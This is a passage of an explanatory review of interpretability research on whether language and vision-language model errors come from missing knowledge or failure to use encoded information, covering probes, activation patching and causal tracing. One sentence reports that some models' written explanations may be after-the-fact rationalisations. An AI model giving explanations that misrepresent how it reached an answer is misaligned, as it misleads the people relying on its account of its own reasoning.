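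In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use only models' answers to distinguish missing knowledge from failed access. The knowledge is in a language model's weights rather than in an image, so "encoded" here means that the model learned a fact in training. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and collected eight responses to each question.

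A fact counts as encoded if the model, given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, can either complete the sentence or answer a question placed after the text. A fact counts as known only if the model passes all four ordinary questions about it. For example, two questions ask where Oasis first played, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model passes a question if more than half of its gradable responses are correct.

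The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly 25 to 33% when they had to answer directly. This gap was clearest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages but could recall only 63.3% of those it had encoded. For the most-visited pages, it encoded 99.5% and could recall 84.6% of those.

Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time but all four only 66% of the time. It would appear to have a serious recall problem even though no question was harder than another. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, which makes the effect smaller, but the size of the recall failure still depends on the stricter standard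 for knowing a fact.

Other results are harder to explain this way. When models built for reasoning generated intermediate reasoning before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, and only 5 to 20% of those they had not encoded. Most models also did worse when a question reversed the order of the original text, but this disadvantage disappeared when they could choose from a list of answers, so they evidently had the information, and the form of the question determined whether they used it.

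### Do abstract-reasoning puzzles test perception?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the models' errors come from misperceiving the grids, although researchers have treated low scores as evidence of weak reasoning. People find the same puzzles much harder when they see the grids as rows of numbers.

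To test the idea, they had a model describe each image in words, one image at a time so that no description could reveal the rule. A model then solved the puzzle with both the images and the descriptions. On three similar benchmarks, a model's own descriptions raised its success rate:

| Benchmark | Model | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
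| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

When LLaVA-1.5 received descriptions from GPT-4o instead, it solved 82.5% of the ACRE puzzles, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o solved by itself. Most of the difference between the two models on this benchmark therefore seems to come from what they extract from the images. The experiments didn't include ARC itself, and both models are now old.

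Wang and colleagues credit the gains entirely to better perception. But in the experiments in the table, the same model wrote the descriptions and solved the puzzles. If its own description of an image supplied the missing detail, its vision encoder must have captured that detail, at least when the image appeared alone. In that case, if representation ends at the encoder's output, the original error was a failure to use the detail. The instructions also told the model to look for things people notice, such as objects and their colours, which may have made the rule easier to find as well as the image easier to read.

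The researchers also read the models' written reasoning for a random sample of puzzles and assigned each error to the earliest step that had gone wrong:

| Benchmark | Puzzles | Errors, images only (perception / reasoning) | Errors with descriptions (perception / reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 50 | 39 / 5 | 24 / 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | 100 | 32 / 6 | 13 / 14 |
| ACRE | 50 | 32 / 6 | 25 / 7 |

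Perception accounts for well over 80% of the errors without descriptions, but perfect perception would not necessarily remove that many. On Mini-ARC, descriptions removed 15 perception errors but added 8 reasoning errors, so the total fell by only 7. A model that misreads a grid may also be unable to find the rule, and sorting errors by the earliest mistake hides the later one. On ACRE, by contrast, GPT-4o's descriptions eliminated the remaining 25 perception errors and added only 2 reasoning errors.

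*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) separately counts the errors that better visual information would correct and those that better reasoning would correct, so it does not have to assign each error to only one cause. It notes that the same benchmark can expose a perception problem in one model and a reasoning problem in another, so the claim that a benchmark tests perception is incomplete unless a model is specified.

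### What written reasoning can reveal

Other hand-sorted samples are less informative. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Reasoning via Functional Attention Control* (2025) reports an inspection of 200 hallucinations, meaning answers that conflict with the image or with the model's own reasoning. About 16% were perceptual errors, 20% were reasoning errors and 10% were both. The paper doesn't explain what the rest were, which is more than half of the sample, or how the cases were sorted. The figures therefore can't show which kind of error is more common.

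The names given to error categories can mislead. *An Analysis of Architectural Impact on LLM-based Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Urgun and Arı, 2025) sorts errors on 1,200 pattern puzzles into types that include "numeric misperception", such as giving a shape's size as 0.3 when it is 0.6. The models received the puzzles as structured text, so these errors did not come from misperceiving an image. The quality of the written reasoning was also a poor guide to accuracy. When the models answered in a single attempt, Llama 3.3 scored 8.31 out of 10 for its explanations and solved 33% of the puzzles, while GPT-4.1 Mini scored 3.14 and solved 47%. Urgun and Arı suggest that some explanations may be after-the-fact rationalisations.

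An obvious mistake in a model's explanation can have several sources. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Reasoning via Functional Attention Control* gives another example, in which a model sees an election map with Texas in blue and is asked whether the Republicans won the state in 2020. The model writes that Texas is red and answers yes. This looks like a perceptual error, and the paper classifies it as one. But the Republicans did win Texas in 2020, so the model could have encoded the blue correctly and still written "red" because of what it had learned from text. Once written, "red" becomes part of the input for the words that follow, so the written reasoning helps explain the final answer, but not why the model wrote "red" in the first place.

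An investigator could repeat the question with a map of an invented country. If the model identifies blue correctly there but still calls a blue Texas red, its associations with Texas are the likely cause. Those associations could act in either the input representation or later processing, because a vision encoder trained on many election maps may itself have learned to link the outline of Texas with red.

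## Evidence from reading internal representations

Suppose a map shows Texas in blue and a model writes "Texas is red". The model may or may not have encoded the blue. An investigator with access to the model's internal values can test this by training a probe to read colours from them. If the probe reads blue where the model answered "red", the error looks like a failure to use the encoded colour.

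### Training a probe at each layer

Theodoridis and colleagues followed the usual procedure in their study of street scenes. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present, so that a probe couldn't succeed by relying on differences in scenery. They ran each image through a vision-language model (VLM) with fixed weights and saved the values at every layer. A layer produces one vector per patch or token, which is too much to store for thousands of images, so they averaged each layer's vectors into a single vector f.

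They then trained a separate linear classifier for each layer:

scores = W f + b

Training adjusts W and b, but not the VLM, so that the highest score matches the correct label as often as possible. For most questions, the researchers trained on 400 images per class at each distance, chose the training settings on another 50, and measured accuracy on 50 more from a simulated town new to the probe. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

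Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but only a fifth of questions with five options, so they also rescaled the accuracy:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Corrected for chance, an accuracy of 90% becomes 0.8 with two options and 0.875 with five. Comparing the corrected accuracy across layers shows where a property starts and stops being easy to read.

A claim about errors also requires applying the trained probe to the items the model got wrong, because a probe can be accurate overall and still fail on most of those items. Suppose a model misidentifies the colour of 10 of 100 traffic lights and a probe errs on 8. The probe is 92% accurate, but if all 8 of its errors are among the model's 10, it identified the right colour in only 2 of those 10.

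### Counting errors with the evidence encoded

Veikherman and colleagues did this count for LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used 6,074 photographs of everyday scenes and asked the models to choose the colour, material or shape of a named object from a list. They counted an error as a use failure only if probes gave evidence of both the object and its correct attribute.

Their attribute probe, VELens, builds on the logit lens. For a photograph of a yellow car, it uses the lens to rank the vocabulary at each visual token inside a box around the car. Each token's score is the share of rival colour words that rank below "yellow". If "yellow" outranks 8 of 10 rivals, the score is 0.8, even if thousands of unrelated words rank higher. VELens averages the scores across the box at each layer, and a simple classifier uses these averages to predict whether the evidence is present.

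The probes were evaluated by AUC, which is how often a probe scores a randomly chosen attribute that is present above one that is absent. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For colour in LLaVA, VELens reached 0.97 and an ordinary linear probe 0.93. The best combination paired VELens with an attention-based object probe and reached 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

By this count, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were use failures. But some of these errors may be artefacts of the labels. The researchers merged "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" into "triangular" to shorten the list of options, so a model that called an octagonal sign "round" would count as wrong.

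"Encoded" here includes the language model's own layers, so evidence counts even when it appears late. In Qwen, evidence for colour rose sharply only near the last layers. Attention then has few layers left to move that information from the visual tokens to the last position, and none after the final layer. A probe can therefore find evidence that appeared too late to affect the answer, although the colour may have been present earlier in a form that the logit lens doesn't show.

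### Allowing for the probe's own mistakes

A probe can miss evidence that is there or report evidence that isn't. To allow for this, Veikherman and colleagues also ran it on altered versions of the photographs behind the errors. In one version they added visual noise to the object, which weakens the evidence. In the other they blurred everything around the object, which makes it stand out. Let μ be the true share of errors with the evidence encoded. Their theorem states that

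1 − n/n₋ ≤ μ ≤ d/d₊

Here n is the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence in the original photograph, and n₋ is the same share after the noise is added. The share in which the probe finds evidence is d for the original photograph and d₊ after the blurring.

The theorem assumes what is called probe dominance. When the evidence is truly missing, the probe must fail to detect it at least as often as it does on the noisy photographs, and when the evidence is present, the probe must detect it at least as often as it does on the blurred ones.

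Errors without the evidence make up a share 1 − μ of the total, and by assumption the probe detects nothing in at least a fraction n₋ of them. So n is at least n₋ × (1 − μ), and rearranging gives the lower bound.

For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The researchers report a lower bound of 77.5%, which implies that n₋ was about 69%:

1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775

If the probe detects nothing in at least 69% of the errors that lack evidence, such errors can make up at most 22.5% of all errors. The lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%. The upper bound is less informative because the blurring raised detection in LLaVA only to 88.8%, which puts the limit at about 95%.

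Nobody can check the assumption directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. The object stays recognisable at the chosen noise level, so the probe should still find some evidence, which supports the assumption. But noise may also remove cues that only correlate with the answer. If a visual token encodes "table" but nothing about the material, the probe might still rank "wood" above "glass", because most tables are wooden. It would then indicate evidence for a wooden table in a clean photograph, but not once noise obscured the table.

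The bound is sensitive to such guesses. The figures above allow for the probe wrongly detecting evidence in at most 31% of the errors that lack it. If the true rate were 80%, the lower bound for LLaVA would fall to 1 − 0.156/0.20, or 22%.

### Directing attention to the object

If the probe correctly identifies errors where the model encoded the evidence, those errors should be easier to correct by increasing the model's use of that evidence. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by increasing the attention from every question word to the visual tokens inside the object's box. In every layer, they multiplied these attention weights by about 7.4 before normalizing all the weights to sum to 1. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the other errors, but it also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong.

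Unlike the bounds, the test doesn't depend on the probe-dominance assumption. The probe's results predicted, though imperfectly, which errors a change in later processing would fix. More attention can't supply evidence that the visual tokens lack, so the 12% must be lucky changes of answer or cases in which the probe missed evidence. Objects with clear evidence may also be larger or easier to recognise, which could make their errors easier to correct for other reasons. About three quarters of the supposed use failures remained, so if the evidence was there, poor attention to the object was not the only obstacle.

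The study covers only questions that can be answered from a single object. Questions about counting or spatial relations require evidence from several places, and a question such as which company made a car also requires knowledge from the language model. Other experiments suggest that results differ between kinds of question.

### Probes before and after the language model

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained linear probes on the outputs of a VLM's vision encoder, projector and language model, and compared them with its written answers. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5 with a language model of 7 billion parameters:

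| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language-model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Counting from 1 to 4 | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

For dog breeds, the information was easy to read after the projector but hard to read after the language model, which suggests that the errors arise in later processing. The effect of a larger language model suggests the same. In the related LLaVA-NEXT, increasing the language model from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised the accuracy of written answers about breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the accuracy of the encoder probe stayed at about 90%.

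The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled photographs of the breeds, whereas only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds. But this advantage is probably too small to explain the gap. CLIP matched the photographs to breed names with 84.0% accuracy without any such training, while a probe on its encoder reached 94.0%.

The results for relative position are reversed. The probe scored 50.5%, while a version of LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters answered 74.0% of the questions correctly. A language model without the image scored 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the arrangement of the objects must have passed through the vision encoder, and the probe failed to read information that was there. Chandhok and colleagues conclude instead that the encoder loses the arrangement and the language model makes up for some of the loss. The data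 processing inequality rules out such a recovery, because the language model receives information about the image only through the encoder.

There are two likely reasons. The encoder probe received vectors averaged over the whole image, which removes most of the information about where things are. It also didn't receive the question, which names the reference object. A probe that could distinguish "side by side" from "one above the other", but couldn't identify which object was which, would score 50%.

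Theodoridis and colleagues show how much the averaging matters. They used probes to detect which of a truck's two blinkers was on. Probes on averaged encoder values did little better than chance. When they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, corrected accuracy at 5 metres rose to about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL.

### Street scenes at a distance

The same study also found errors that look like encoding failures, which became more common with distance. Theodoridis and colleagues placed pedestrians, traffic barrels, trucks and bicycles 5 to 50 metres away. Probes on the later encoder layers detected a pedestrian or barrel almost perfectly up to 20 metres, but less well from 30 metres on. For the truck's blinkers, even the probes that kept left and right separate picked up too little information at 20 metres or more, and the language model's layers did not recover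 it.

Later layers sometimes made weak information easier to read. In Ovis2.5, the corrected accuracy for a pedestrian at 50 metres was 32% higher at the language model's last layer than at its first. The researchers suggest that the question helps by indicating what to look for. Detection at 50 metres was still worse than at short range.

To compare models and probes fairly, the researchers also trained probes on the last position's vector after the final layer, so that both relied on the same values. These are some of the results at the shortest distance for each question:

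| Model | Question | Model accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | Which blinker is on? | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5 | Which blinker is on? | 50% | 99.9% |
| DriveFusionQA | Which side of the road is the pedestrian on? | 63% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 45% | 60.5% |

The vector that determined InternVL3.5's answer contained the information about the blinker, yet the model did no better than always giving the same side. Qwen3-VL's errors on the walking pedestrian are closer to an encoding failure at this boundary, because the probe also did poorly.

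A gap as large as InternVL3.5's may have a shallow cause. If a model scores "left" higher when the left blinker is on, but always scores it above "right", subtracting a constant from the score for "left" would correct its answers. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of how VLMs compare images, warns that a gap that disappears after such an adjustment is not evidence of a deeper failure. Theodoridis and colleagues found a related problem, in which several similar words split the probability of one answer. A model may give "none" and its variants more total probability than "yes", and still pick "yes" because no single variant scores as high. A simple classifier that used a few such words closed most of the gap in some cases but made no difference in others.

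### What a probe can get wrong

The standard worry about probes is that a classifier with enough training data may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network already encodes. Chandhok and colleagues checked for this with a control task, retraining the probes on randomly shuffled labels. Accuracy fell to between 5% and 26%, depending on the task and stage, which they take as support for their method.

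Random labels are a weak check because no classifier can predict them on new images, however much it can learn. A stricter control would give each dog breed an arbitrary label and keep it the same in training and testing. A probe that did as well on these labels as on a real property, such as breed size, would be learning the task from its training data.

A probe gives better evidence when it is tested on data unlike its training data. Theodoridis and colleagues took probes trained on simulated streets and applied them to real photographs. The probes detected pedestrians with 82 to 98% accuracy and counted them with 62 to 90%, so they had not merely learned features specific to the simulator. VELens is less able to learn the task itself because it receives only one number per layer. A version that shared one classifier across all colours could also detect a colour missing from its training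 data.

A probe may also read information that the model doesn't use. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examined images that conflict with what a model would predict from text. Probes could identify the visual attribute with an AUC above 0.86 in every model, only a tenth of the way through the layers. Yet the strength of the encoding barely predicted which answers were right, with an AUC of 0.528 over 3,451 model-item pairs. This supports the paper's view that weak encoding did not cause the errors. It also means that an investigator can't explain a particular error just by showing that the information was present, since it was encoded about as strongly when the model answered correctly.

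To test whether models use the information that probes found, Theodoridis and colleagues added the direction a probe had learned for "no pedestrian" to a model's internal values and asked the model to describe the scene. In 94 to 100% of valid cases, depending on the model, the pedestrian disappeared from the description while the rest stayed accurate. The test was lenient because a case counted as a success if adding the direction at any of several strengths worked. Even so, DriveFusionQA changed the number of pedestrians it reported in only 3 of 38 cases, although probes could read the number well. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) uses "encoded" only for what its measurements show and tests separately whether the encoded signal affects the answer.

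The opposite mistake is to miss information because it isn't encoded linearly. Suppose a network marks a red light with +1 or −1 and a green light with 0. A linear probe on that number can't separate the colours, but a network that first squares the number can. A more powerful probe can also separate them, but it is more likely to learn the task itself. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that this problem doesn't arise after the final layer. Only a linear step remains between that layer and the scores, so information that no linear probe can extract there can't help the model answer.

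### Comparing distances between items

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, avoids training a classifier. The investigator takes a set of items, records the network's internal values for each one at a given stage, and calculates the distance between every pair. A common choice is

distance(i, j) = 1 − cosine similarity of s(xᵢ) and s(xⱼ)

where s(xᵢ) is the vector for item i at that stage. This gives a table of distances for each stage. The investigator makes another table from the model's answers, showing how often it confuses each pair, and asks at which stage short distances go with frequent confusions.

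Suppose a model names the colour of traffic lights, and the average distances between the colours are as follows:

| Pair | Distance after encoder | Distance after projector | Confusions per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and amber | 0.60 | 0.10 | 30 |
| Amber and green | 0.50 | 0.45 | 8 |
| Red and green | 0.70 | 0.80 | 2 |

After the encoder, amber and green are the closest pair, but the model rarely confuses them. After the projector, the closer two colors are, the more often the model confuses them. Red and amber move close together in the projector, so it may cause the confusion between them. With three pairs, this match in order would occur by chance one time in six, so a real analysis needs many more items.

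A match does not prove that the short distances caused the confusions. The model might confuse red with amber because the two words occur in similar sentences, while their vectors happen to be close for another reason. A mismatch isn't conclusive either, because distances reflect every difference between two vectors, including weather and background, whereas later layers may respond to one small component that carries the colour. A linear probe can find such a component even when it hardly affects the distances.

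Comparisons across stages and models also need a baseline. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network's depth and width can distort measures of similarity. One remedy is to shuffle the items in one table many times and check how often the shuffled version matches as well as the original.

### Information that the next stage can't read

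A probe trained on labelled examples can learn to identify an object from whatever representation an encoder uses, but the language model may never have learned to identify that object from the projector's output. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue in *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* (ICLR 2026) that such mismatches between image and text representations explain many simple failures of VLMs.

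The main experiment in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) connected a vision model to a language model using image-text pairs that left out certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, which both models had already learned. A small captioning model built this way mentioned the missing concept for 1.2% of images that showed it, compared with 84.0% after training on the full data. For a version of LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 21.5% and 87.3%. One model described a woman with an umbrella as "holding a colorful kite in a field".

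A probe on the vision encoder would detect the umbrella, since the encoder came from a classifier trained to recognise umbrellas. By that test, the error is a failure to use the representation. But neither component had become worse at its task, and the encoder's output was the same in the systems that succeeded. The failed system lacked training that connected this part of the encoder's output to the right word.

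Gideoni and colleagues explain why training on other concepts doesn't fill the gap. A projector that is a linear map must preserve every sum. If the image vector for "zebra" equals the vector for "horse" plus one for "stripes", its output for "zebra" must equal its outputs for "horse" and "stripes" added together. In general, a linear map can send every image vector vᵢ to the matching text vector wᵢ exactly if, for all numbers aᵢ,

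Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0

If the zebra relation holds for both images and text, a projector trained only on horses and stripes will also map zebras correctly. If it holds only for images, no linear projector can map all three correctly.

The researchers found that such relations often differ. They tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" by computing queen − king + man and checking whether "woman" was among the ten concepts nearest to the result. Every text model passed more than 75% of the time, and every vision model less than 45%. They also compared the similarities between photographs with the similarities between their captions, much as in representational similarity analysis. The typical difference was 3.3 times as large as between two text models. For instance, two photographs with a similarity of 0.96 had captions with a similarity of 0.44.

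These measurements don't strictly rule out a linear map. When vectors have more dimensions than there are concepts, they may be linearly independent, in which case some linear map will fit every concept in the set. Such a map could still fail on new concepts. The experiment with missing concepts is better evidence because it tests whether the connection holds beyond the training examples.

Gideoni and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist in larger models because images and captions contain different information. For example, a caption that says "green" leaves out the shade. Herbst and colleagues give some reason to think the mismatch can shrink. They find that image and text representations still become more alike as language models improve, provided that the captions are clean and informative. However, these representations remain much less alike than those of two models of the same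 kind.

It is also uncertain how many ordinary errors the mismatch explains. Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders. Versions whose image representations were more like the language model's tended to do better on four benchmarks of simple visual failures, including the CLIP-blind pairs, but the correlation was much weaker on two tests of visual and spatial reasoning. This pattern fits their explanation, but the encoders also differed in their training. The researchers acknowledge they have not yet shown that reducing the mismatch reduces the failures.

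## Evidence from causal tracing and activation patching

A probe may detect "blue" in a photograph's visual tokens even though the model answers "yellow". To test whether this color information influences the answer, activation patching replaces the activations that carry it with activations from another run.

### The procedure

Patching needs two inputs with different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The steps are as follows:

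1. Run the model on the donor prompt, here the Eiffel Tower, and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the recipient prompt, the Colosseum, and record the scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the recipient prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position overwrite the model's values with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the scores again.
5. Repeat for other layers and positions, which gives a map of where the copied values matter.

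If "Paris" overtakes "Rome" after step 4, the copied values carried something that the model uses to name the city.

In many experiments the recipient is a damaged version of the donor's own prompt. Researchers then call the donor run "clean" and the recipient run "corrupted", and they measure how much of the damage the patch undoes:

restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it brought back the clean result completely.

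In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give an example in which a language model completes a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 after they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". If copying one clean state into the noisy run raised that probability to 0.400, the restoration would be (0.400 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 43%.

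The same patch looks stronger when measured in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The log odds of "Seattle" are −6.9 in the corrupted run, −0.4 after the patch and 2.5 in the clean run, so the patch restores 69% of the difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the difference between the two answers' logits, partly because probabilities can hide components that work against the right answer. If "Seattle" already has a probability of 0.001, a harmful component can lower it by at most 0.001.

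Results also depend on how researchers corrupt the input. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the subject of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped the subject for a similar one instead, the peak was barely visible. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, and they recommend using swaps instead.

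### Copying one position or a whole layer

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying the donor's activations at every position of one layer into the recipient gives exactly the donor's output, provided that the two inputs have the same length and each later layer reads only the layer before it. This is because nothing from the recipient's input can then reach the output. Restoration is therefore 100% at every layer, so a whole-layer patch cannot show that any particular layer is special.

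The state at a single token position usually doesn't carry all the input information that later layers use. In one example, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Copying either word's state at an early layer from one review into the other moved the model's output about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the other word's state still came from the original review.

A patch at one position can therefore have no effect because the information is somewhere else, is spread over many positions, or has not arrived yet. The last position, for example, contains nothing about the photograph before the first layer, but determines the answer by itself after the final layer. If patching it has no effect, the investigator chose too early a layer.

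### Tracing facts through GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought this approach to language models in a 2020 study of gender bias. They used causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues applied it to factual recall and named their version causal tracing.

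Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of 1,000 factual statements, which lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one hidden state at a time to its value from the run without noise. Restoring states at the last position in the prompt had strong effects in the final layers, as they expected. They also found an unexpected effect earlier, at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring the state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies them to the last position.

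The averages hide much variation between facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeats the calculation and reports a less stable pattern, in which many individual facts show no clear division between an early and a late site. The early peak is also the one that faded when Zhang and Nanda replaced noise with swapped subjects.

### Locating a fact and changing it

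If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing the fact should work best there. Meng and colleagues developed ROME, an editing method that alters the weights of one MLP so that the model outputs, for example, that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME worked well in the middle layers that tracing had identified.

Hase and colleagues checked whether the two results were connected. For 652 facts that the model GPT-J completed correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

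Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. Inserting a false fact is also a different task from removing the source of a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of edit. In the one most like tracing, the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

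These results are further evidence that a successful repair doesn't prove where the fault was. They also mean that tracing a fault correctly may not reveal the easiest place to repair it.

### Dormant pathways and backups

Patching can also produce an effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers copy only one direction of a state.

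Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for red lights and −1 for green ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every photograph, but the model would answer "red" if it were 1. Copying the whole state from a red run to a green run changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the answer stays the same. But copying only the component along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers increase equally, changes the green state to (0, 1), and the model answers "red". This patch changes the second number, which never varies in ordinary runs, only because the two runs differ in the first number, which has no effect on the answer.

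Makelov and colleagues suggest that this explains the puzzle about editing. A small change to a layer's weights can create a working pathway there whether or not the layer stored the original fact.

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to detect the problem. When a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up approximately to the effect of copying the whole. In the two-number example, copying along the other diagonal would lower the second number to −1, which cancels the first effect. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In a sentiment task, one direction that they had trained to change the answer moved it three times as far as replacing the entire input did. They attribute most of these excesses to the training objective and note that other researchers dispute whether "dormant" correctly describes the original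 case.

Backup components cause the opposite mistake. They compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes that part look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports backup components even in models trained without randomly switching parts off. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds such compensation in many attention heads in later layers, although it is usually incomplete.

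In VLMs the compensation can be almost total. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, studied two routes from the image to the answer in Qwen3-VL-4B. On the direct route, the last position reads the visual tokens itself. On the other, the question's tokens collect the information first and the last position reads it from them. To see which route the model uses, they ran it on one image but replaced the states of the question's tokens, at every layer, with those from a run on a different image. They then checked which image the answer matched:

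| Task | Answers that followed the question's tokens, simple shapes | The same, natural photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relation between two objects | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Position of one object in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

The model named objects by the direct route, in which the last position attends to the visual tokens. Yet when Salazar and colleagues blocked all of that attention, the model's accuracy didn't fall. In another test, they replaced the photograph with random noise and supplied only the question-token states from the original run, and the model still named 82% of the objects in natural photographs. An investigator who had only blocked the direct route would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use it. The route also depends on the wording of the task, since listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted object naming partly onto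 the route through the question.

### Early-layer and late-layer causes of factual errors

The experiments on facts were mostly about how models produce right answers. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied the same methods to wrong answers in three models that are now old. It started from the view that early and middle MLPs retrieve facts about a subject and later attention selects the one that answers the question. In this view, an error could come from either step.

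Researchers sorted the errors by applying the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer, they counted it as retrieved and attributed the error to the later selection step. Otherwise, they attributed the error to the earlier retrieval step.

| Model | Errors blamed on early retrieval | Errors blamed on late selection |
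|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 67.3% | 32.7% |

This rule makes it easy to count a fact as retrieved. If a word's rank were random and independent at each of 32 layers, the word would reach the top 1% at least once 28% of the time. The real rate of accidental hits should be lower because ranks at neighbouring layers are far from independent, but some of the "late" errors may still be cases where the model never retrieved the fact. Yu and colleagues also warn that the lens is only approximate in early layers.

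They used patching as a separate check. They added random noise to the subject's embeddings, kept the noise that shifted the model's preference towards the right answer, and then swapped single states between the noisy and ordinary runs. Early MLP outputs at the subject had the largest effects for the errors they had attributed to retrieval, while late attention outputs just before the answer had the largest effects for the others. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but a shift towards the right answer doesn't necessarily mean the model recalled the fact. The noise may simply have weakened the wrong answer's association with the subject, which was often strong in the late errors.

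### An encoded answer that patching did not release

*Encoded but Disconnected*, by Genpei Zhang, takes the same approach to VLMs. The main experiments concern errors by LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Zhang used its hardest version, in which the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the picture. LLaVA tends to say yes on such questions, and the other two models tend to say no. Zhang divided the errors into three classes:

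- In a prior-override error, the wrong answer is the one the model tends to give anyway.
- In an encoded-but-disconnected error, the wrong answer goes against that tendency, and the logit lens ranks the right answer first in at least one middle layer.
- In a perception failure, the wrong answer goes against the tendency, and no middle layer ranks the right answer first.

The definition of prior-override says nothing about whether the model encoded the object, so that class can contain both encoding failures and use failures.

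The right answer ranked first in some middle layer in 74.5% of LLaVA's errors, 91.0% of Qwen's and 68.5% of InternVL3's. Zhang then patched states from other runs into the failed ones. Patching whole hidden states corrected the answer in none of 50 pairs for LLaVA, none of 44 for Qwen and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3 at any one layer and position. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer does not causally affect the final one.

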